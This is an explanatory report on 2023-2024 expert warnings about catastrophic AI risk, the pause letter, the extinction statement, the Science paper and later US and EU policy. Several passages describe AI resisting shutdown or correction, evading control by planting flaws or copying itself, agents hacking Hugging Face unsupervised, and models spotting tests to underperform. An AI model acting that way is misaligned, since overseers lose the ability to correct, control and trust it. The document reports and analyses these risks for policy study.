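# Expert warnings about advanced AI and what governments did: the calls of 2023 and 2024

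## What the experts warned of and what counts as government action

In 2023 and 2024, leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and the heads of several AI companies said publicly that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity, and they asked governments to act. Their best-known appeal is a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of the leading AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

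The warnings concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas earlier programs each did one job. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. To build one, developers run data through a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths so that the next attempt is slightly better. After enough of these adjustments, the network can do things that no programmer specified, and its developers understand only poorly how it does them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading system from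 scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small.

### The dangers named in the warnings

Misuse is the simplest danger to explain because a human supplies the intention. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic would have to choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and spread it, and most people would fail early for lack of training. A model that answers questions like a patient expert could prevent some of those failures. When the 2023 statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, listed bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics among the dangers, as Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. The evidence since then is suggestive. Bengio and colleagues write that models can give expert-level laboratory instructions, and that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to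 new models because their tests could not rule out that the models can give novices real help. This does not show that they can, and researchers still find it hard to judge how much the need for equipment and materials holds an attacker back.

Cyberattacks follow a similar pattern. Software contains mistakes, and an attacker who finds one before the owner does may be able to use it to break in. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions by itself) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and groups linked to states already use such tools. Defenders can also use them to find and fix flaws in their own code, and it remains uncertain which side gains more. A cyberattack would not ordinarily threaten the human species, but the extinction argument includes it because it could lead to something worse,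 such as a false alarm in a nuclear early-warning system.

Loss of control, which needs no human attacker, means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct them or shut them down any longer. The usual argument for this risk starts with training, which rewards results, so a developer can see that a model scores well without knowing exactly what it has learned to pursue. The second step is the claim that a system will do worse at almost any long-running goal if someone switches it off or rewrites the goal, so resisting both would serve the goal. If the system also plans, persuades and breaks into computers better than people do, its resistance may succeed, and it may harm people who stand in its way without having any malice towards them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the second step. He expects a machine to have no drive for self-preservation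 unless its designers put one there.

Most versions of this argument assume superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described to the news agency AFP how AI might wipe out humanity, in an article Geo News published as *Doomsday tech* (2026). An out-of-control system could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or could talk people into nuclear war. It might also do something nobody has thought of; chimpanzees, Russell said, could not list all the ways in which humans might wipe them out. That comparison explains why the warnings include so little detail about how a catastrophe would happen, but it also leaves sceptics with little to check. Russell added that such fears do not concern current systems, and that human misuse is the greater risk for the next year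 or two.

Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, likewise judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without supervision. In mid-2026 OpenAI's agents, operating without human supervision, hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. This met half of the definition of loss of control, since the agents did something their operators had not wanted but the company could still correct them. In August OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls.

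The remaining danger is that AI speeds up its own development. Building AI is intellectual work, so a model that does this work well can help build a better one, which helps build the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". Whether progress accelerates depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of further improvements, and on how soon shortages of computing power, data or electricity slow the work. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The times would be 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total would never reach 24 months. If instead each generation made research 10% faster but the next improvement took 20% more work, each step would take about 9% longer than the last (1.2 divided by 1.1), and progress would slow. Bengio and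 colleagues think a dramatic acceleration before 2030 is plausible, and so is a plateau.

Self-acceleration would bring the other dangers closer and leave less time to respond, though it harms nobody directly. In the first of the two invented cases, two generations of models would go by in 18 months. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take just as long to come into effect, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

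### What a stated probability of catastrophe means

People who discuss these dangers often express them as a percentage called "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. A p(doom) is one person's degree of belief after weighing arguments and indirect evidence. It differs from an insurer's estimate of the chance that a house will burn down, which is based on counting fires in many similar houses, because there is no collection of civilisations that built superintelligence to count.

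A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about three in ten of the days given a 30% chance of rain. An estimate of the probability of extinction cannot be checked this way because there is no series of cases to count, and humanity's survival would be consistent with an estimate of either 1% or 50%.

Two people who give different figures for the risk from AI may not disagree, because a figure means little without an outcome, a period and a condition. Some people mean the death of everyone, while others mean any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of such ruin at nearly one half and the chance that most people die at about one fifth, both within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. Some figures are also conditional. A person who sees a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2040, and a 20% chance of catastrophe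 if it does, can truthfully answer "20%" or, multiplying the two, "10%".

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra whom Geo News also quotes, calls the percentages "absolutely unscientific". He is right if science requires a measured frequency, but people can only use judgement to estimate the chance of an event without precedent, and an informed person can express their worry more precisely with a number than with "quite" or "very". Abbass still wants governments to regulate AI, so the case for regulation does not depend on accepting anyone's p(doom).

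### What governments can do

A government that takes a warning seriously can respond in several ways, most of them familiar from other fields. The weakest is a declaration, in which states announce what they believe or intend. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 created no legal duties when the United Nations adopted it, though later treaties turned much of it into law. A voluntary commitment is stronger because a company or state promises particular conduct, but breaking the promise carries no legal penalty. Chemical manufacturers made such promises about safety under the Responsible Care programme, which began in Canada in 1985.

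A reporting duty is a legal requirement to disclose information. Since the 1980s, US factories above a certain size have had to disclose how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. This lets regulators and neighbours see the releases but does not by itself limit them. Mandatory testing also requires a maker to examine the product. In the United States, an accredited laboratory must test most children's toys before they go on sale, but no official approves each toy.

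Under licensing, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trials and approved it, so the company bears the burden of proof and delay keeps the product off the market. Russell wants the same for AI, and cites aviation, medicine and water supply as precedents. Prohibition, finally, removes the possibility of approval, but a strict rule with weak enforcement can achieve less than a modest one that officials check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining.

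All the instruments with legal force must specify which models they cover. Lawmakers have often used a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and the US executive order of 2023 used 10^26. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about a month to reach the European threshold.

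A developer can estimate the total before training begins, by a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with one multiplication and one addition as the token passes through the network and roughly four more operations when the algorithm works out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds it.

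This makes compute an attractive trigger, since nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, but it is also a crude one. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. This longer computation doesn't count toward the training total, so a model can become more capable without getting closer to the threshold.

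### Three questions for judging a response

Three questions are a better guide to an instrument's effect than its name. The first is whether it is binding, meaning that it creates a legal duty that an authority can enforce with penalties or orders. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, more accurately called it voluntary.

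A legally binding rule can still fail to address the danger experts warned of. A duty to label AI-generated pictures, for example, does nothing about pathogens. A test before public release comes too late if a company first uses the model inside its own laboratories, where self-acceleration would begin and loss of control could begin. The SAFE AI Act is unusual in covering this stage. Hashim and colleagues note that government evaluators would test models before internal use as well. Even a well-timed test can mislead, because models can increasingly tell a test from real use.

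The last question is whether a measure lets anyone stop a model. Reporting duties and published safety plans may bind a company without giving officials the power to halt a release. Governments sometimes find that power outside their AI policy. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Ten days later Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a binding government directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It is hard to say whether the directive addressed any of the dangers in the warnings, because by Anthropic's account the government did not specify its national security concerns.

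### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that includes reporting duties for developers of the largest models.
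- 1–2 November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit.
- 20 May 2024: Twenty-five researchers set out proposals for governments in the journal *Science*.
- 1 August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
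- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower law on transparency about frontier models.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary assessment before release.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- 4 December 2026: Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills on the table in Congress.

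## The open letters of 2023: a call for a pause and a statement on extinction

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Some people who shared the letter's concern could not accept its specific demand. Many more of the field's leaders signed the statement, partly because it did not commit them to any particular action.

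### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. Besides extinction, it warned of machine-made propaganda, the loss of satisfying jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every important developer. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, overseen by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would have to meet this standard of proof, which is the one used in criminal courts. If the laboratories could not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium.

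The letter did not define how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run. But OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4, so only OpenAI knew the limit. An outside estimate, which the institute published in April, put GPT-4's compute at about eight times that of the next largest known model, Google's Minerva. If the estimate was right, Google could have trained a model with nearly eight times Minerva's compute and stayed within the letter's terms while OpenAI paused. The institute responded to worries about rivals by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

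More than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed by the time the press reported the letter, and the count later reached 31,810. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both advised the Future of Life Institute's staff on the text, along with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The total is poor evidence of expert opinion, since members of the public could add their names online and some people maliciously added the names of others. The institute's list of prominent signatories is more informative. As of 5 May, it included three DeepMind researchers, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

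Some people who did not sign the letter thought it asked for the wrong thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, wanted an indefinite halt instead, because he thought learning to control such systems might take several decades.

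The fixed six-month period was hard to defend because it had no connection with how long the safety rules would take to write or whether a given model was dangerous. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, the researcher Jonas Schuett called the institute's plan "not particularly realistic" and described an alternative in which developers would run specific tests for dangerous capabilities and pause only if a model failed. They would pause for as long as the problem lasted and as often as it recurred. Pauses would then depend on evidence, though this works only if the tests detect the danger. The institute also moved away from a fixed period. Its September 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for developing it and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely.

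### The institute's plan for governments

On 12 April 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause*, a policy paper for governments to use whether or not the laboratories complied with the call for a pause. The most restrictive of its seven recommendations concerned access to chips. A developer that wanted a large amount of specialised computing power would first have to complete a risk assessment, with a plan for reducing the risks it found. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have to check who their customers were, as banks do. Governments would monitor the use of data centres, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. The institute chose compute as the point of control because officials can measure it and few companies supply the most advanced chips, whereas data and algorithms are much easier to copy undetected.

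Independent auditors would carry out a second check before release on general-purpose models trained on large amounts of compute. They would examine, among other things, whether a model could be used as a weapon, and the developer would need their certificate to deploy it.

Together these two recommendations come close to licensing, and the check on chips would apply before a company could use a new model internally. The institute wanted regulators to be told about "unauthorized" training runs, which implies that somebody could refuse authorisation, but it did not say who would judge a risk assessment or what level of risk would be too high.

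The institute's remaining, more conventional proposals included national AI agencies with enforcement powers and strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, which would make them pay for harm even if nobody proved them careless. It also asked for hidden marks in models so that companies could trace leaks, which Meta could not do when its LLaMA model leaked online that March. It called for standards to identify AI-generated content and for laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. On research funding, it contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimated 100 people working full-time on making AI safe, a figure it described as probably too low.

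The institute conceded that governments might not do all this within six months. This weakens the original request, since laboratories could have completed the pause and resumed training before any of the new rules existed.

### What the companies asked for

In the same weeks, company heads began asking for regulation. On 16 May Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do, Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences, as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. In one respect this went further than the pause letter's six-month moratorium, because a licensing agency can keep a model off the market indefinitely.

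According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them, and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". When Durbin asked about legal responsibility for harm, Altman said that companies like his bore a lot of it but that users did too, and that he did not yet know the right answer. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation" at the point where the technology meets society. This would cover a hospital's or a bank's use of AI, but not obviously a dangerous model still inside a laboratory. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, asked for a cabinet-level body in the United States and an international agency.

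Durbin doubted that a US agency could do anything about AI from abroad. Altman replied by citing the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He thought the United States could use its power over the companies and the supply of chips to set standards that other countries would have to follow.

Six days later Altman and two colleagues developed this idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that any project above a threshold of capability or compute would eventually need to answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely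 a company deployed a model. They also proposed that governments might merge the leading projects into one, or that developers might agree to limit how much capability grew each year. They suggested that companies begin by voluntarily following some of the authority's likely rules, and that individual countries then make them law.

OpenAI wanted no such regime for models below "a significant capability threshold", but did not say where that threshold should be. It argued that current systems carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. The proposal would therefore have placed very strong controls on future systems but few new burdens on the products OpenAI was selling.

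OpenAI also rejected a complete stop. It argued that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year and more groups were trying, so stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. This argument is in some tension with the rest of the plan, because an authority that could find and inspect every project above a compute threshold would already have much of the information needed to enforce a stop. If costs kept falling, smaller projects would become dangerous too, and the authority would have to watch more of them.

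### Twenty-two words on extinction

At the end of the month, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which included none of these proposals. The 22-word statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had the idea of using one sentence instead of a letter so that more people could agree to it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*) that experts who disagreed about the particular dangers or remedies could still sign, whereas a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message.

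The center also kept the statement short to create "common knowledge" that many experts took these risks seriously. Researchers who are privately worried may keep quiet to protect their reputations if each believes the others are not worried. A public list of signatories shows all of them at once that others share their concern. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their fears only in private.

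By this measure the statement succeeded. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed at the start, and the center confirmed their identities by email or personal contact, which avoided the false names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute. Gates signed, although he had rejected the pause. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI, also signed, as did professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Signatories from other fields included Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, who told Meyer he had watched the world ignore warnings about the climate 35 years earlier. Musk, Wozniak and Meta's leaders were not on the list.

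A legislator who agreed with every word of the one-sentence statement on extinction would still not know what to draft. It contains no probability, no date and no account of how extinction might happen. "Mitigating" the risk could mean paying for research, licensing models or banning them. The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics does not clarify which is meant, because governments treat those dangers very differently. International inspectors monitor nuclear material, for example, while much preparation for pandemics consists of surveillance, stockpiles and vaccines.

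Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies. Meyer suspected that its lack of detail had attracted executives, since the statement advertised the power of their technology without limiting what they could do. Whatever the signatories' motives, a signature is evidence that they took extinction seriously, but not that they supported a pause, a licence or any other measure.

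### What happened in the following weeks

No leading laboratory announced a six-month pause. On 10 May, seven weeks after the letter, Google said it was already training Gemini, its next generation of models. Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time", so the company could claim to meet the letter's terms without having accepted them. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

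The institute had foreseen that competition would be the main obstacle. It believed that the laboratories wanted a pause but felt pressure to continue. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals and does little for the world's safety if they carry on. A pause therefore needs either a promise that all the developers trust or an authority that can compel them to stop, which is why the letter named governments as the fallback.

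Governments did not take up that role. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, urged states to put its existing recommendation on AI ethics into practice. President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met company heads in May. After the extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully", and the White House press secretary said that the risks had to be mitigated before society could seize the opportunities. According to the law firm Pillsbury, several senators from both parties, including Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a new federal agency at Altman's hearing. But TribLive's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules. European lawmakers were further ahead, working on an AI Act that the European Commission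 had proposed in 2021.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority issued a binding order for OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The authority was concerned about privacy and the protection of children, and its order had no effect on the training of more powerful models. The more direct responses to the warnings came later and were not binding. US companies made voluntary commitments in July, and governments held a summit at Bletchley Park in November.

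### The objection about present harms

Some critics thought the warnings were harmful even if governments never acted on them. They argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from damage that AI already does. These critics included people whose work the Future of Life Institute had cited. The first reference in the pause letter is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). *Stochastic Parrots* argues that large language models string words together according to probability, without reference to meaning, while using a great deal of energy and repeating the prejudices in their training data.

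Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the pause letter in a joint statement on 31 March 2023. They supported some of its recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also objected to describing software as a powerful mind. They argued that this hides the people and companies who build and sell it and who should answer for the results.

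Bender repeated the charge when the extinction statement appeared. In a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) quotes, she accused "AI bros" of shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from their own practices, including "data theft" and "scaling of biases". In another, she said people should be concerned about the harm that corporations do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

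The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges" and that it had supported rules against both. For example, its policy paper recommended audits that would cover systems affecting people's rights, such as a credit-scoring system that discriminates against an ethnic group. In October 2023 it joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in calling for three US policies to address both kinds of harm. Hendrycks similarly replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

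The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI. Its leaders wanted the international authority to concentrate on existential risk, and they thought society would probably deal with the risks of existing systems appropriately. A government that followed this advice would have built its strongest institution for systems that did not yet exist. That would be reasonable if the future danger is much greater, but Bender and her colleagues opposed this order of priorities.

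Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction reduce people's concern about AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, was published in the journal PNAS in 2025. In three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. They then compared how worried the groups were about different risks. They had registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable comparison after seeing the data.

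Hoes and Gilardi found that reading headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. If the critics were right about public attention, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants were also much more worried about the immediate harms overall. This is compatible with a poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023, in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future, because people can believe in a distant threat and still worry more about a near one.

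The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people can only worry so much and worrying about extinction leaves less concern for other harms. However, they measured what people reported after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. They also did not test the complaint that talk of powerful minds hides the responsibility of companies. Nor did they examine how legislators divide their time. Even if people can be very worried about two things at once, a parliamentary committee with room for one AI bill has to choose what goes into it.

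## The 2024 paper in Science: what 25 researchers asked governments to do

On 20 May 2024, a day before the second AI safety summit opened in Seoul, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. The paper explained why they expected trouble and gave legislators a much longer list of measures to put into law. The 25 authors included Stuart Russell, the economics laureate Daniel Kahneman, who had died that March, and Andrew Yao, the first Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, the paper was a Policy Forum article, the journal's format for commentary on policy, so it offers arguments and proposals but no new experiments.

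### The argument

The researchers had posted most of their reasoning in October 2023 in a draft, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. It begins with the speed of progress. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later AI systems could write software. Technology companies had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. A note in a slightly later version with the same title gives the figures behind this claim. Alphabet, Google's parent company, held $113.8 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2022, and Sam Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. A thousand times $100 million is $100 billion, which Alphabet could just about have paid. AI had also begun to speed up its own development by writing code, collecting data and helping to design chips.

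The researchers saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, since programs already beat people at some narrow tasks and a digital system can run in millions of copies. They concluded that AI might outperform people in many critical domains within the current decade or the next, and that governments must take this possibility seriously. Their evidence supports that conclusion but not a forecast. We cannot predict what a model could do just from knowing that a company can pay for a much larger training run, and the researchers admitted they did not know how long the missing capabilities would take to develop.

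Autonomous systems, which plan, act in the world and pursue goals, add a separate danger. They act on their own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it. A criminal could give an autonomous system a harmful goal, or a well-meaning developer could do so by accident while trying to give it a good one. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues describe how the system might avoid correction by winning people's trust, acquiring money, planting flaws in the software it writes, or copying itself across servers as computer worms do. The comparison with worms is imperfect, because a worm is a tiny program that runs on ordinary machines, while a frontier model needs many specialised chips and so can run in fewer places.

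People could also lose control even if no AI system escaped or deceived anyone. Suppose one insurer lets an AI system settle claims while its rival pays staff to check every decision. If the system is usually right, the rival has higher costs and must drop the checks or lose customers. The researchers thought governments and armies could face the same pressure, until AI systems held critical roles that nobody had decided to give them. This part of the argument depends only on competition between people, so Yann LeCun's objection that machines will have no drive for self-preservation does not answer it.

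Research on safety was not keeping up. According to the University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, a figure that excludes companies' unpublished work. The researchers also thought that better models would not solve the problem by themselves, because a more capable system is better at producing false but convincing work and is therefore harder to supervise. Developers also could not predict how models would behave in new situations, and they sometimes discovered a model's abilities only well after its release.

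Finally, the researchers thought AI developers would be tempted to save money at other people's expense, the way a factory does when it dumps waste in a river. Governments had built institutions to manage such temptations in medicine, finance and nuclear energy, but had nothing comparable for AI. By May 2024 they had discussed frontier models and introduced some guidelines, but the researchers called these efforts "simply incommensurate" with the progress that many experts thought possible.

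### The requests

Most of the requests concern the few most powerful models. The researchers wanted to spare academic research and small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy. With the details already given in the draft, they asked for the following:

- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.
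- Governments should establish expert institutions that can act quickly, with far more funding than almost any current plan would give them.
- Developers should register frontier systems while they are still building them, and report incidents.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers and monitor both model development and the use of supercomputers.
- Regulators should have access to models before release, to test whether they can copy themselves, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible.
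- Risk assessments should be mandatory and rigorous, with enforceable consequences, and developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.
- The law should hold developers and owners accountable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
- Safety requirements should tighten automatically when AI reaches set capabilities, and relax if progress slows.
- For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy in important social roles, and halt development and deployment. They should also be ready to control access and to require security that can withstand hackers working for states.

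Under the one-third share, a company with a $9 billion AI research budget would have to spend at least $3 billion on safety and ethical use, but it could be hard to audit which work counts. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could count all of that work towards its third.

Whistleblower protection and incident reporting would give regulators information that companies may prefer to withhold. An engineer who sees a manager skip a safety test is more likely to report it if the company cannot legally fire her for doing so. Incident reports let other developers fix a fault before it causes worse harm, as reports of near misses do in aviation.

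The researchers also borrowed the "safety case" from aviation and other dangerous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer has to write it and convince the regulator. Who carries this burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is for AI.

### How an automatic trigger would work

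A hypothetical law shows how the burden of proof and the automatic tightening fit together. The law names one dangerous capability: helping untrained people carry out the laboratory steps for growing a virus. Testers switch off a new model's safeguards and recruit 60 people with no laboratory training. Half may use the model and half may use only the internet, and everyone attempts the same steps with a harmless virus. The law allows a gap of at most 20 percentage points between the two groups' success rates. If the gap is larger, the developer may not release the model until its safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them and the model is secure against theft.

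Six of the 30 people with only the internet succeed (20%), and so do nine of the 30 with the model (30%). The gap is 10 points, half the limit. But the groups are small, so luck could account for much of the result. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.22

or 22 points either way. The model may give no help at all, or it may raise the success rate by as much as 32 points.

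The test results cannot establish whether the model exceeds the limit, so the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. The release goes ahead if the regulator carries it, and the stricter rules apply if the developer does. The developer could repeat the test with 300 people in each group. If the success rates stayed the same, the margin would shrink to about 7 points and the plausible gap would lie between 3 and 17, below the limit. A developer that carries the burden of proof therefore has a reason to pay for better tests.

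Once a model reaches the capability limit, the stricter rules take effect without a new vote, which matters if models improve faster than parliaments legislate. If no model ever reaches the limit, the rules never apply, so people who expect slow progress give up little by accepting such a law. Jonas Schuett's alternative to the six-month pause used a similar principle. The trigger also depends on what a model can do, which a compute threshold measures only indirectly.

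The scheme depends on the quality of its tests, and the researchers listed better tests among the unsolved problems. A model that detected the experiment and performed below its ability would stay under the limit. Somebody also has to choose the 20 points. And a law can name only the dangers that people have thought of.

Until the laws were ready, the researchers wanted companies to publish "if-then commitments" for outsiders to scrutinise. These were detailed promises to take specific safety measures if they found specific capabilities in their models. But a company can weaken its own promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and Russell stressed in the press release that the paper called for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

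### Ten million dollars against 6.7 billion

The University of Oxford also publicised a comparison to show how little money was going to AI oversight. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested frontier models, had an annual budget of $10 million, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had $6.7 billion. But the FDA oversees food, medicines and medical devices from thousands of companies, while the institute dealt with a handful of developers and could not keep a model off the market. The comparison shows that the institute could not have done for AI what the FDA does for medicines, but it doesn't show how much AI oversight should cost.

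The institute's successor, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is still allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The FDA's total budget has risen to $7.069 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*, so the ratio of the FDA's budget to the center's has grown to about 707.

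Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the right figure. Even $100 million would be about one-seventieth of the FDA's budget.

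The FDA also offers a model for raising the money. Between fiscal 2021 and 2026 its funding from Congress grew by about 2%, while its income from fees on the companies it regulates grew by more than 30%. AI developers could pay similar fees, although a regulator that depends on fees may become reluctant to offend the companies that pay them.

### From the draft to the published version

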